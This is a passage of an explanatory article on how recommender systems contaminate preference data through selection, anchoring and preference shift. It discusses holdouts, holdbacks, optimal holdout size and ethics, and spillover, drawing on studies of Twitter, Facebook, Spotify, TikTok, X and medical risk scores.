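# Keeping preference data free of AI influence: holdouts, random exploration, logged-data methods and unassisted decisions

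## How AI influence gets into the record of what people want

Preference data are the records from which a computer system infers what people want. Some of the largest collections belong to recommender systems, the programs that pick the next video on a short-video app, fill the home page of a streaming service or order the products in an online shop. Each entry is a *preference signal*, such as a click, a purchase, a star rating, a ranking of two options or a stated answer. A recommender uses these signals to predict what a person will like, then shows them the items with the best predictions. The signals are hard to interpret because people mostly click on what the system showed them and often see its prediction when they rate an item. *Contamination* is the part of a preference signal that an AI system's output caused.

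Several designs keep some of the data clean. A company can withhold recommendations from a random group of its users, or show some items by chance. Analysts can try to work backward from stored records. A doctor or a judge can write down a decision before seeing what an algorithm advises. (Medicine and the courts come into it because much of the research on unaided decisions took place there. The question was usually whether a judgment was accurate, and a want has no answer key, so those results carry over to preferences only with some care.)

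### One turn of the loop

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes a recommender as a repeating series of steps: it makes recommendations, collects the responses, and retrains on everything collected so far. Each recommendation is based on a prediction. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines one of China's largest short-video apps, where a swipe sends a request to the server. The system narrows billions of videos to several million candidates, scores each one on predictions of how long the user will watch and whether they will like or share it, and sends the 10 to 20 best to the phone. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more. The system uses those responses to update the list of numbers that represents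 the user's tastes, which changes the scores that determine the next batch.

A recommender system's influence can enter the data at two points, before a person watches something and after. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022) rightly emphasize this difference in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*. Designers intend a recommendation to affect what people choose to watch, but not how they rate the film afterward. Engineers usually treat that rating as ground truth, using it both to retrain the system and to check how accurate its predictions were.

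### Selection

A hypothetical film service offers only comedies and documentaries. Ana likes both, while Ben likes comedies and finds documentaries dull. In the first week the service happens to recommend comedies to both of them, and both watch and give high ratings. After retraining, the model scores comedies higher for each of them, so in the second week the service recommends more comedies and gets more high ratings. After a few months, it has nearly identical records for Ana and Ben, even though their tastes differ.

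Ana's record is accurate, since she did enjoy all those comedies, but it lacks her response to documentaries because the service almost never showed her one. This kind of contamination is called *selection*, and it arises because people respond mostly to what the system shows them, though they can also search. Krauth and colleagues give a similar example of two viewers who both like drama, where one also likes horror and the other science fiction. They point out that a single science-fiction film, recommended at random, could have distinguished the two.

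People seek out films they expect to enjoy, so ratings lean toward the positive even without a recommender. Adomavicius and colleagues argue that a recommender makes this skew considerably worse. It also makes a missing click ambiguous, since a user who didn't click on a documentary may have disliked the look of it or never saw it listed.

The error can also perpetuate itself, because a system that underrates some kind of video for a user seldom shows that kind and so gathers almost no evidence that its estimate is too low. Luo and colleagues think they found this happening on a real platform. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform gave a small ranking boost, between 1 and 5 a.m., to short clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. A random tenth of users were eligible, and for each of them the boost switched off after one clip. The campaign was meant to reduce late-night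 use, but late-night use rose by 14.75% relative to the control group and was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Over those eight weeks, the share of eligible users' recommendations that went to games was 3.9% larger than in the control group, and the share that went to books was 2.4% smaller.

Luo and colleagues argue that the clips revealed an appetite for celebrity entertainment that the platform had been underserving, and that the retrained system then acted on it. That seems plausible, but the eligible users also watched a larger share of whatever the platform served them, in almost every category. Better matching would produce that result, and so would a change in the users themselves. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one extra video can steer the loop for two months, but weaker evidence about which kind of contamination was responsible.

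Simulations can separate people's preferences from AI influence, because the programmer sets the preferences. The best-known early example is *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017), which simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. At every step, ten new items arrived and each user consumed one item they hadn't consumed before. Users knew, on average, 98% of the value an item would have for them, but their choices also depended on its position in the list. An item in tenth place kept only about 16% of its appeal. Chaney and colleagues tested six ways of ordering the list, including a random order and an "ideal" order based on the users' true tastes, which no real system could know. In one version, each algorithm trained once, halfway through. In the other, it retrained at every step after the first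 ten, on data shaped by its own earlier recommendations.

When the algorithms were trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal order, and then the difference faded. With repeated retraining, every algorithm except the random one made users' choices overlap more than their tastes warranted, and the overlap kept growing with each cycle without making anyone better off. Users who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had converged most on their nearest neighbor's.

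Tastes in this model never change and users never see a predicted rating, so selection causes the whole effect. The result matters mainly for this reason. The model is small and its algorithms are simple by today's standards.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) started from real purchase histories on Amazon and listening histories on Last.fm, then simulated two years of monthly retraining with eight different recommenders. The simulations varied the share of choices that came from recommendations, from none to all. On Amazon, heavier reliance on recommendations concentrated purchases on fewer products, in one case raising the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality with a maximum of 1, from 0.71 to 0.95. On Last.fm, it had little effect. Each person's own consumption narrowed over time in both datasets, whatever the share of recommended choices. Recommendations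 should not be blamed for all of this narrowing, because the simulation's rule for unaided choices draws 40% of a person's candidates from things they have already bought or played, which by itself would tend to narrow consumption.

### Anchoring

Now suppose the film service prints a predicted rating beside each title. For one group of viewers it prints 3 stars beside a certain documentary, and for an otherwise identical group it prints 4. After everyone watches and rates the film, the second group's ratings will be roughly a third of a star higher. This is *anchoring*, in which a displayed prediction or piece of advice pulls a person's answer toward it. Adomavicius and colleagues call the result "preference pollution".

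A long series of experiments has measured the size of the effect. In the original ones, reported in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), people in a laboratory first saw a rating that supposedly came from a recommender, then watched television programs and rated them immediately afterward. Their ratings moved in the same direction as the displayed rating, and the relation was nearly linear. Summarizing this and later work, Adomavicius and colleagues estimated that each one-star change in the displayed rating shifted people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars on a five-star scale. They found the effect for films, television programs, songs and jokes. It appeared both when the experimenters invented the displayed ratings and when they slightly raised or lowered a real system's predictions.

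*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018) partly addresses the concern that people were just careless because their answers had no consequences. Participants named a price between 0 and 99 cents for digital songs. Raising the displayed rating by one star raised what they would pay by almost 20%. The rating still influenced them even when they had to listen to the song before naming a price.

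In the textbook account of anchoring, a person who is unsure of an answer starts from whatever number is at hand and stops adjusting too early. This explains ratings of a song that finished ten seconds ago less well than ratings of a film seen a year ago. Repeating a number on the same scale can't be the whole cause either, because predictions shown in stars changed how many cents people would pay. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the recommender was, which suggests that they treat the prediction partly as information about their own taste.

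A list of recommended titles with no ratings attached produced no discernible bias in later ratings, so a service that shows no predictions may largely avoid the problem. Graphical displays of the prediction weaken the bias, but no design that shows the prediction has removed it. Replacing the algorithm's prediction with other users' average rating does not help, because the average anchors people about as strongly. There is little research on how long the bias lasts, so a rating someone gives a month after seeing the prediction may or may not be nearly free of it.

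Anchoring also makes the system look more accurate than it is. Suppose viewers who saw no prediction would give the documentary 3 stars on average, and the service displays 4. Its prediction is off by a full star. But viewers who see the 4 give 3.35 on average, so the service records an error of only 0.65, and about a third of the real error is missing from its accuracy statistics.

If the service showed each new group of viewers the previous group's average, the one-star error would shrink to 0.35 and then to about 0.12. But a simulation in *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* (Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius, 2022) found that deliberately distorting the predictions for a few items, for a short time, had long-lasting effects on what users consumed. Large biases did disproportionately more damage than small ones, and they harmed less popular items more.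 The effects probably lasted because anchoring influences which items get recommended. A film with unfairly low ratings drops out of the recommendations, and then few people watch it and correct the ratings.

### Preference shift

*Preference shift* occurs when earlier exposure to a service changes what a person wants. After a year of comedies, Ana has favorite comedians and has mostly lost the habit of sitting through a documentary. If the service turned off every recommendation, hid every predicted rating and showed her the full catalog in alphabetical order, she would still pick a comedy. Her choice would reflect her changed tastes rather than a limited menu or a rating on the screen.

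It differs from the other two in an awkward way. With selection and anchoring there is still a taste behind the signal that a better measurement could recover. After a preference shift, an accurate measurement of what Ana wants today includes the service's influence. (Whether that is bad is a separate matter. People also acquire tastes that they are glad to have.)

The evidence here is thinner, and much of it is theoretical. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, model how a user's interests can narrow toward the content that a recommender supplies. Facebook (2021), where several of them worked, wrote that amplification can happen "for certain user behaviors". The review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) distinguishes a loop in which users change their preferences from one in which only recommended items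 get feedback, and uses "feedback loop" for the second unless it says otherwise. Chaney and colleagues assumed fixed tastes on the grounds that recommendations may not change underlying preferences, especially over short periods. That may well be right over a week, but it shouldn't be assumed over ten years.

### The response with a recommendation and without one

Statisticians write Y(1) for a person's response to a film if the service recommends it, and Y(0) for the response if it does not. These are called *potential outcomes*, and the difference between them, Y(1) − Y(0), is the effect of the recommendation. At any one moment, a person either gets the recommendation or doesn't, so one of the two values is always missing.

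Suppose the film service recommends a new documentary to the subscribers with the highest predicted interest, and 25 in every 100 of them watch it. If the service had left it off their home pages, 10 in 100 would have found it anyway. For subscribers in general the figures are 5 with a recommendation and 2 without. An analyst who compares the targeted group with everyone who got no recommendation sees something near 25 against 2 and may conclude that the recommendation is enormously powerful, or that the targeted group adores documentaries. The gap of 23 has three sources:

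- 8 points come from the targeted group's greater interest to begin with (10 against 2).
- 3 points come from what a recommendation does for anybody (5 against 2).
- 12 points come from the targeted group's stronger response to being recommended the film (a rise of 15, where the average person's is 3).

Only the 8 points would remain if the recommendation disappeared. Of the 25 views that the service records, the recommendation caused 15.

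In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) did this calculation for Netflix, using viewing data from about two million American users and a catalog of some 7,000 titles. Recommending a title to an average user roughly tripled the chance of watching it. For a typical recommended title, greater prior interest accounted for 51.3% of the gap, the general effect of a recommendation for 6.8%, and the targeted users' stronger response for 41.9%. The recommendation therefore caused a little under half of the gap, the sum of the last two shares.

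These figures come from a statistical model that estimates Y(0) using the random variation Netflix already builds into its recommendations. The researchers checked the model against a five-week experiment with about a million users in each arm. Its predictions of how viewing would move between titles correlated well with what happened (0.86), but this check does not directly test the percentages above.

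Their Y(0) is the user's response when one title is removed from today's recommendations and the user's viewing history is left unchanged. The model infers the user's current tastes from that history, which years of earlier recommendations helped shape. Y(0) therefore excludes the effect of today's recommendation but still includes any earlier preference shift. Removing that shift too would require the response of a person whom the service had never influenced, which is much harder to obtain.

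The same notation covers anchoring. If the response is a rating and the treatment is a displayed prediction, Y(0) is the rating Ana would give after watching the film without having seen any prediction. Some philosophers and psychologists doubt that wants exist before people choose, so "uncontaminated" can only mean free of this system's influence.

Every design for collecting cleaner signals invites the same four questions:

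- Which kinds of contamination does it remove? An alphabetical catalog takes the service's ordering out of Ana's next choice and leaves a year of preference shift in it.
- How many people and items does it cover? Clean ratings of fifty films from a few hundred volunteers are a thin basis for predicting what everyone else makes of the rest of the catalog.
- How current does it stay? Tastes move and catalogs change, so a clean sample starts to age on the day someone collects it.
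- What does it cost? Somebody gives up useful recommendations, or time, or revenue. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that switching Netflix to entirely random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%.

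## Withholding recommendations from a random group, and how large the group should be

The surest way to learn what people choose without recommendations is to stop making recommendations to some of them. When the film service launches its recommender, it picks 1% of its subscribers at random and shows them a plain catalog, with the newest films first and no predicted ratings. Each new subscriber then has a 1-in-100 chance of joining this group, called the *holdout*. Because its members are chosen at random, the holdout starts with the same mix of tastes as everyone else, and any later difference between the groups comes from the recommender or from luck.

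The service keeps the same people in the holdout permanently. A recommender can't have directly changed the tastes of people who never used it, so a permanent holdout that starts on launch day can keep out preference shift as well as selection and anchoring. If the service drew the group two years after launch, it could include Ana after she had spent two years watching recommended comedies. Drawing a new group every month would have a similar problem, because nearly everyone in it would have just been using the recommender.

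The service has to record what appeared on these subscribers' screens as well as what they played. Otherwise, as in the recommender's own data, it can't tell whether a subscriber passed over a title or never saw it. It also has to track who cancels, because a plain catalog will annoy some subscribers into leaving, and those who stay may be unusually fond of browsing.

When the service retrains its model, it can use the holdout's records for testing or training. Testing how well the model predicts held-out people's choices exposes errors, but the model still learns from contaminated data. Training on the records gives the model clean data, but usually requires many more people in the holdout.

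A *holdback* is a smaller intervention. The service withholds a single recommendation, at random, from someone who otherwise receives them as usual. One evening Ana's home page lacks a documentary that the system would have put there, and the service waits to see whether she finds it on her own. She loses very little, and the service can do the same to every subscriber now and then. But her choice that evening, like the Netflix model's Y(0), still includes any earlier preference shift. (Companies use the two words loosely. Twitter called its experiment a "holdback", though it excluded whole accounts.)

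### Twitter and Facebook without ranking

In 2016 Twitter began ordering its home timeline by predicted interest and set up a holdout, which *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) describes. A random 1% of accounts worldwide kept the old timeline, which showed tweets and retweets from the accounts they followed, newest first. Another 4%, the comparison group, got the ranked timeline. Twitter assigned existing accounts in June 2016 and new ones at sign-up, and each account kept its assignment permanently. By 2020 nearly two million accounts in the holdout were active on a given day.

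Users in the comparison group, which had the ranked timeline, could temporarily switch to the newest-first one. Huszár and colleagues still counted those who switched in the ranked group. This was the right choice, because dropping them would have left a group made up of people who like ranking.

Twitter used the holdout's data, one of the largest known collections of clean preference signals, only to test its ranking models, not to train them. It trained the models on data from the comparison group and from most of the accounts outside the experiment. It routinely checked the models' predictions against what held-out users did, and the results influenced which features it released.

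Huszár and colleagues used the experiment to measure how ranking changed the reach of politicians' tweets. They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second, and compared the share of each group that saw tweets from a given party between April and August 2020. In Canada, ranking raised the reach of Liberal legislators' tweets by 43% and of Conservative legislators' tweets by 167%. In Britain, it raised Labour's reach by 112% and the Conservatives' by 176%. In six of the seven countries they studied, the main party on the right gained more than the main party on the left.

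The Canadian figures also show how large selection effects can be. If a fixed share of the people who see a party's tweets like one of them, ranking would multiply the number of people who like a Conservative tweet by 2.67 and the number who like a Liberal one by 1.43. An analyst who counted likes would see a marked move to the right in a population whose preferences had not changed.

The holdout removed ranking only from the home timeline, where users spent most of their time. Held-out users still got personalized search results, trends, notifications, advertisements and suggestions about whom to follow. Those suggestions could affect even a newest-first timeline, because the accounts a person follows supply everything in it. The people they followed were mostly using the ranked version, so ranking could also influence held-out users through them.

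Twitter had run the experiment for about five years when Huszár and colleagues described it. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and there seems to be no public record of whether the holdout continued.

In February 2018, a Facebook researcher ran a more abrupt test, almost completely turning off feed ranking for 0.05% of users. Kantrowitz (2021) reported this from a leaked internal document in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* quotes the main findings. Engagement fell significantly, and users hid 50% more posts. They spent longer scrolling in search of something interesting, so they saw more advertisements and Facebook earned more from them. They also saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there.

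I don't think this measures what people want when no algorithm is influencing them, and the public pages show why. A feed without ranking still has an order and a supply of posts, and whoever posts or comments most will fill it. People's responses to such a feed are free of the ranking model's influence, but the feed itself is rather bad.

The hidden posts are still useful because this feed produced many more records of dislike than an ordinary feed does. Ranking normally gives a low position to posts a person is likely to dislike, so few of them are seen.

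The 2018 test also began with people who had used the ranked feed for years, and it provides little evidence about long-term effects. Techdirt points out that the extra revenue might have disappeared if annoyed users had eventually left.

### Spotify's holdbacks

Spotify already withheld a small random share of its recommendations as part of routine testing. Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models*, used those holdbacks to train the recommender for part of its home screen. They wanted to stop using space for items that a listener would play anyway, such as a new album by an artist whose page the listener checks every week.

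The existing model was a neural network whose shared layers process facts about the listener and the item and feed several "heads" that each make one prediction. The main head, trained only on cases in which the recommendation appeared, predicts p₁, the probability that the listener streams the item after seeing it recommended. Vlontzos and colleagues added a second head, trained only on holdbacks, to predict p₀, the probability that the listener streams the item without the recommendation. The shared layers were trained on both kinds of case.

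Spotify measured p₁ and p₀ over different periods, so subtracting p₀ from p₁ doesn't give the effect of the recommendation. After showing a recommendation, Spotify counted a stream only if it came within minutes or hours. After withholding one, it counted streams for two days, since people take longer to find things on their own. Suppose 30% of listeners stream an album within a few hours of seeing it recommended, and 25% of those who didn't get the recommendation stream it within two days, a difference of 5 points. If 40% of the first group had streamed it by the end of the second day, the two-day effect would be 15 points.

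The two sets of cases also differ because some holdbacks involve recommendations that the listener would never have seen. Spotify logs a holdback when its server would have sent a recommendation, but there is a gap of about 30% between what the server sends and what appears on people's screens.

Vlontzos and colleagues avoided the subtraction by setting a separate threshold for each prediction. The system shows an item only if p₁ is high enough and p₀ is low enough. They tested this for two weeks on millions of users, against a version with the same network that used only p₁. Adding the threshold on p₀ cut recommendations shown by 7.1%. Listening to recommended content fell by 0.37%, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from −0.86% to +0.21%). This is good evidence that Spotify could drop those recommendations with little loss of listening to recommended content.

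They also infer that the other 93% or so of recommendations were already "incremental", meaning that the listener would not have discovered the content without them. That doesn't follow, because the size of the cut depends on the threshold for p₀, and Spotify chose its thresholds in advance to reach a target reduction without hurting consumption. A stricter threshold would have removed more recommendations, and the same reasoning would then have given a figure lower than 93%.

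In the previous section's documentary example, 25 of every 100 subscribers in the targeted group watch the film with a recommendation, and 10 would watch it without one. If the film service withheld recommendations only from people with a p₀ above 15%, and everyone in this group had a p₀ of 10%, it would make all 100 recommendations. By Spotify's reasoning, all 100 would be incremental, but only 15 would cause a view.

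A direct test would be to withhold a random sample of the recommendations that pass both thresholds, then count everyone's streams over the same two days. Spotify's holdbacks make this feasible.

As a source of clean data, holdbacks cover all kinds of users and stay current. But Spotify can withhold only what it was about to recommend, so holdbacks provide no data on items the system never considered for a listener, and much of the selection remains. A listener may also find a withheld album elsewhere in the app, and p₀ counts that as discovery without a recommendation.

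Training on holdbacks also brought the main head's predictions closer to the actual frequency of streams than the old model's were, especially where the predicted probability was high. Vlontzos and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to separate a listener's liking for an item from the effect of recommending it. That may be right, though extra training data of any kind might also have helped.

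### Why ordinary records cannot replace a holdout

A company with billions of records from people who received recommendations may wonder why it needs a holdout. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) gives the most careful answer. It studies medical risk scores, which estimate a patient's chance of some illness so that doctors can decide whom to treat.

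When a risk score helps doctors prevent illness, it also biases the data used to update it. Suppose a score gives patients with high blood pressure a high risk of heart disease. Their doctors prescribe drugs, and fewer of the patients fall ill. If the hospital then refits the score to its latest records, high blood pressure will look less dangerous than it is, and the new score will give patients who have it a lower risk.

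Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write f(x) for the risk of a patient with characteristics x under ordinary care without the score, and g(x) for the risk when doctors use the score. The hospital needs f to build a good score, but if it uses the score for everyone, it observes only g. Suppose 4 in 100 patients of some type fall ill when doctors use the score. The hospital's records would be the same whether 8 would have fallen ill without the score, in which case it halved their risk, or 4 would have, in which case it had no effect.

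The hospital can't work out f even with an assumption about how the score helps. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume that a more accurate score prevents more illness, in a precise proportion, which gives an equation connecting f and g. But the equation concerns averages over the whole population, while f has a separate value for every type of patient, and they construct many different versions of f that satisfy it equally well. The hospital also can't use data from before it adopted the score, because risks drift over time in ways that nobody can predict exactly, which is why the score needs updating.

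Records of who received treatment look more promising, because the hospital could ask doctors how they would treat each type of patient without the score, then combine their answers with the outcomes of treated and untreated patients. But if the score leads doctors to treat every patient of some type, the hospital has no untreated patients of that type to learn from. Doctors also respond to unrecorded details, such as how frail a patient looks. The score changes how much weight they give these details, so the patients they treat now differ from those they would have treated before the score was introduced, even when the records match.

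Patients who had a score but no treatment don't form a natural holdout either, because ordinary care includes treatment for some people. Patients whose doctors never adopted the score are a better candidate, as long as both the patients and the doctors are typical. The film service's nearest equivalent would be subscribers who switched recommendations off, but they are probably not typical.

The same argument applies to preferences if f is what people would watch without recommendations and g is what they watch with them. If a service recommends to everyone by a fixed rule, it can't use its records to separate the two. It therefore needs some deliberate randomness, and a holdout is one way to get it. The important difference from medicine is that a film service controls exactly what it shows, can log it, and can vary it at random, which a hospital usually can't do with treatment.

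### How many people to hold out

A larger holdout gives the next model more data to learn from, but leaves more people without its help. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues express the total cost as

ℓ(n) = k₁·n + k₂(n)·(N − n)

Here N is the total number of people and n is the number in the holdout. The average cost per person is k₁ in the holdout and k₂(n) for everyone else, which depends on n because the holdout's data train the model they use.

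Each person added to the holdout loses the benefit of the model, k₁ − k₂(n), but their data makes the model slightly better for the other N − n people. One more record helps many people when the holdout is tiny and hardly anyone when it includes almost everyone. The best size lies in between, where the loss and the gain are equal.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such size under four assumptions. The cost to a held-out person doesn't depend on how many others are held out. More data always improve the model. Each additional record improves it by less than the one before. And a model trained on very little data is worse than none, while one trained on enough data is better. The proof looks at the slope of the total cost:

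ℓ′(n) = k₁ − k₂(n) + k₂′(n)·(N − n)

With no holdout, the slope is negative because the model is worse than having no model and is improving quickly. When everyone is in the holdout, the last term is zero and the slope is positive. The slope rises steadily as the holdout grows, so it crosses zero once.

Here is an invented example. The film service has a million subscribers, and it measures cost in hours per month that they waste on hunting for films or watching ones they dislike. Let k₂(n) = c + a/n, where c is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model and a/n is the extra cost of having limited data. Substituting this into the formula and setting the slope to zero gives

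n* = √(aN / (k₁ − c))

Suppose a perfect recommender would save each person 0.1 hours a month, so k₁ − c = 0.1, and let a = 10. A model trained on 100 people would then be no better than the plain catalog. The best holdout has √(10 × 1,000,000 / 0.1) = 10,000 people, or 1% of subscribers. The table shows the hours lost each month, compared with giving everyone a perfect recommender.

| People held out | Hours lost in the holdout | Hours lost by everyone else | Total |
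|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 9,990 | 10,090 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 1,990 | 2,490 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 990 | 1,990 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 490 | 2,490 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 90 | 10,090 |

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the side of a larger holdout. A holdout that is 9,000 people too small raises the total from 1,990 hours to 10,090, while one that is 9,000 too large raises it only to about 2,420.

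The best size grows with the square root of N. With 100 million subscribers it would be 100,000, ten times as many but only 0.1% of the total. Big services can therefore hold out a much smaller share of their users than small ones. The square-root relationship depends on the error shrinking in proportion to 1/n. If the error shrank more slowly, like 1/√n, the best size would grow roughly as N^(2/3), and the share would fall more slowly as N grows.

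The formula applies to a holdout used to train the model, and it assumes that the model learns from nobody else. A real recommender would probably combine the holdout's data with everyone else's, so it could use a smaller holdout. If the holdout is used only to test the model, the number of people needed hardly depends on the size of the service. About 10,000 people are enough to estimate the share who watch some film to within one percentage point, whether the service has one million subscribers or a hundred million. Separate estimates for different groups require more people. Huszár and colleagues, for example, considered only countries where Twitter's holdout had at least 100,000 accounts.

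So far the calculation covers one round of training. Tastes drift between rounds, so if the service always retrains at the same interval, each subscriber loses some recommendation quality, on average, because the model is out of date. This part of the total loss grows in proportion to N, however good the holdout is. To slow that growth, a larger service has to retrain more often, and each round needs new holdout data.

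Suppose the service holds out N^a people per round and retrains N^b times a year. Ignoring constants, it faces three costs:

- The cost of outdated models is N^(1−b), since more frequent updates leave less time for drift.
- The cost to held-out people is N^(a+b), the number per round multiplied by the number of rounds.
- The cost of limited training data is N^(1−a), since the error per person falls as the holdout grows.

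The largest of these dominates when N is large, so the service does best by making them equal. They are equal when a and b are both 1/3, and each cost then grows as N^(2/3). If the number of subscribers rises a thousandfold, the total cost rises at most about a hundredfold.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the alternatives do worse, with losses that grow at least in proportion to N. A model that nobody updates goes out of date for everyone. Refitting it to contaminated records leaves people worse off now if the current model is inaccurate, or later if it is accurate, because an accurate model changes people's outcomes a lot and so badly distorts the records the next model learns from. Any other method that leaves a lasting average error has the same problem, because more data won't remove that error.

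These results assume that a different person arrives each time, as with pregnancies or new patients, but the film service's subscribers come back every evening. If the service drew a fresh holdout for each round, the new members would already have been exposed to recommendations. If it kept the old holdout, the same people would go without recommendations every time. The formula for the best size accounts for neither problem.

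Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues illustrate the method with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. A score called ASPRE helps doctors decide who should take aspirin to prevent it. In their example, a population of five million has 80,000 pregnancies a year and the score is updated every five years, so N is 400,000. The best holdout has 10,271 women, about 2.6% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval from 8,103 to 12,438. A second method, which assumes less about how the score improves with data, gives 13,313. The expected number of cases over five years is almost the same either way, 8,172 and 8,164, so the exact size matters little near the optimum.

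The original patient data were not public, so the researchers used synthetic records designed to resemble them to estimate how the score improves with more data. The example shows how to do the calculation, but a health service should not copy the number.

### The ethics of withholding

The obvious objection to a holdout is that it denies some people a benefit so that others can have a better one. Those 10,271 women would go without a score that helps doctors prevent a serious illness. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give two values for the risk without a score, 0.022 and 0.0235 cases per pregnancy. As a rough estimate, the holdout would have about 17 more cases over five years than if its members had received the score if the first value is right, and about 32 more if the second is.

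Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call considering a holdout an ethical imperative, and reply that refusing to hold anyone out also harms people. Without a holdout, the score becomes inaccurate for the whole population and more people suffer in total, though nobody can identify them in advance. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings it is intolerable for even one person to go without a score, which makes k₁ infinite in their formula. A health service in such a setting has to accept a less accurate score. They think holdouts are easier to justify where the stakes are low and ordinary care is usually adequate, as with tooth decay.

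This argument is strong as a claim about totals but weaker as an answer to a particular woman in the holdout, who may reasonably ask why nobody consulted her. Her objection is much weaker for films, since she would lose a few minutes to browsing, and some people would prefer the plain catalog.

In 2021 TikTok changed its algorithm to stop users from receiving long runs of harmful content. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, reports that TikTok kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. The company wanted to measure whether the safer feed reduced engagement. According to a confidential company document, the group included a 16-year-old boy whose feed contained a stream of depressive and self-harm content, and who died by suicide in February 2022.

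Two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, asked TikTok why its control groups included minors (Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*). New York's attorney general, Letitia James, added the experiment to an existing lawsuit. TikTok acknowledged running tests in which some users keep the original version, but denied that the tests make the platform less safe for those users (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026, *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*).

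TikTok's control group still got recommendations, from an older algorithm, so it was not the kind of holdout that yields clean preference data. The company withheld a protection from its members. The defense that Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues offer would be hard to apply here, because TikTok's purpose was to learn how much safety reduced engagement, and the people left out had no prospect of a safer feed from what it learned about them.

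The group was also far larger than the measurement required. With a tenth as many people, or 1.5 million, TikTok could have estimated the share who open the app on a given day to within about 0.08 percentage points.

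## How AI influence reaches people who are held out

Random assignment makes the holdout and everyone else alike on the first day, but it doesn't stop AI influence from reaching the holdout afterward. A film-service subscriber who sees the plain catalog still has friends who use the recommender. She also chooses from films that the service bought with the recommender in mind. Unless she joined the holdout when she signed up, she may have used the recommender for years before being held out.

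The usual analysis of an experiment assumes that a person's response depends only on which group they are in. *Spillover*, in which AI influence reaches the holdout through other people, shared data or the supply of items, violates this assumption. Earlier exposure is a separate problem because it changes both groups before the experiment begins.

### People who used the system before

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between a ranked feed, which was the default, and a chronological one limited to accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active US users through a polling firm, recorded which feed each person had been using, and paid them to spend about seven weeks on a feed chosen at random. 4,965 people finished. About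 three-quarters had started on the ranked feed, so the study tested both turning the algorithm on for people who had been without it and turning it off for people who had been using it.

Switching the algorithm on moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21). The index covered policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching it off moved the index by 0.02, which was indistinguishable from zero.

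The second comparison included 3,759 people and the first only 1,206, so a small sample can't explain the second result. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the index would have fallen by about 0.12. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a fall of that size.

Gauthier and colleagues think that followed accounts explain much of the difference. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to the ranked one followed conservative accounts at the end, against 8.0% of those who stayed. People switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one kept the accounts they already followed. The researchers also examined the contents of each person's chronological feed, whether or not the person was using it. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the share of posts in it from conservative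 accounts was 9 percentage points higher for those switched to the ranked feed than for those who stayed. Few participants supplied this data, and the interval is wide (2.6 to 15.5 points), but this is the most useful result here for anyone designing a holdout, because the contents of the chronological feed depended on whether its owner had recently used the ranked one, even though the chronological feed itself involves no ranking.

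Ana's equivalent is her saved list, which would still be full of comedies after the film service moved her to the plain catalog.

An experiment that withdraws a recommender therefore compares people who have used it for years and still do with people who used it for years and then stopped. Neither group shows what someone who never used it would want. If Ana's tastes changed in the first year because of the recommender and then stayed the same, an experiment in the third year would find no effect, however large the change was.

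The best-known withdrawal experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 US election. Participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platforms than the average US user, while those on the chronological feed spent 37% more, about a fifth less than the ranked group, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). On Facebook, the chronological feed showed 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% fewer uncivil posts. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

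Gauthier and colleagues suggest that lasting effects of earlier exposure help to explain this. That may be true, but several of the Meta study's main outcomes were measures of polarization, and on X even switching the algorithm on didn't change partisanship or hostility between parties. A group that had never seen Facebook's ranking might have been just as polarized. The Meta result is therefore consistent with earlier influence but isn't evidence of it.

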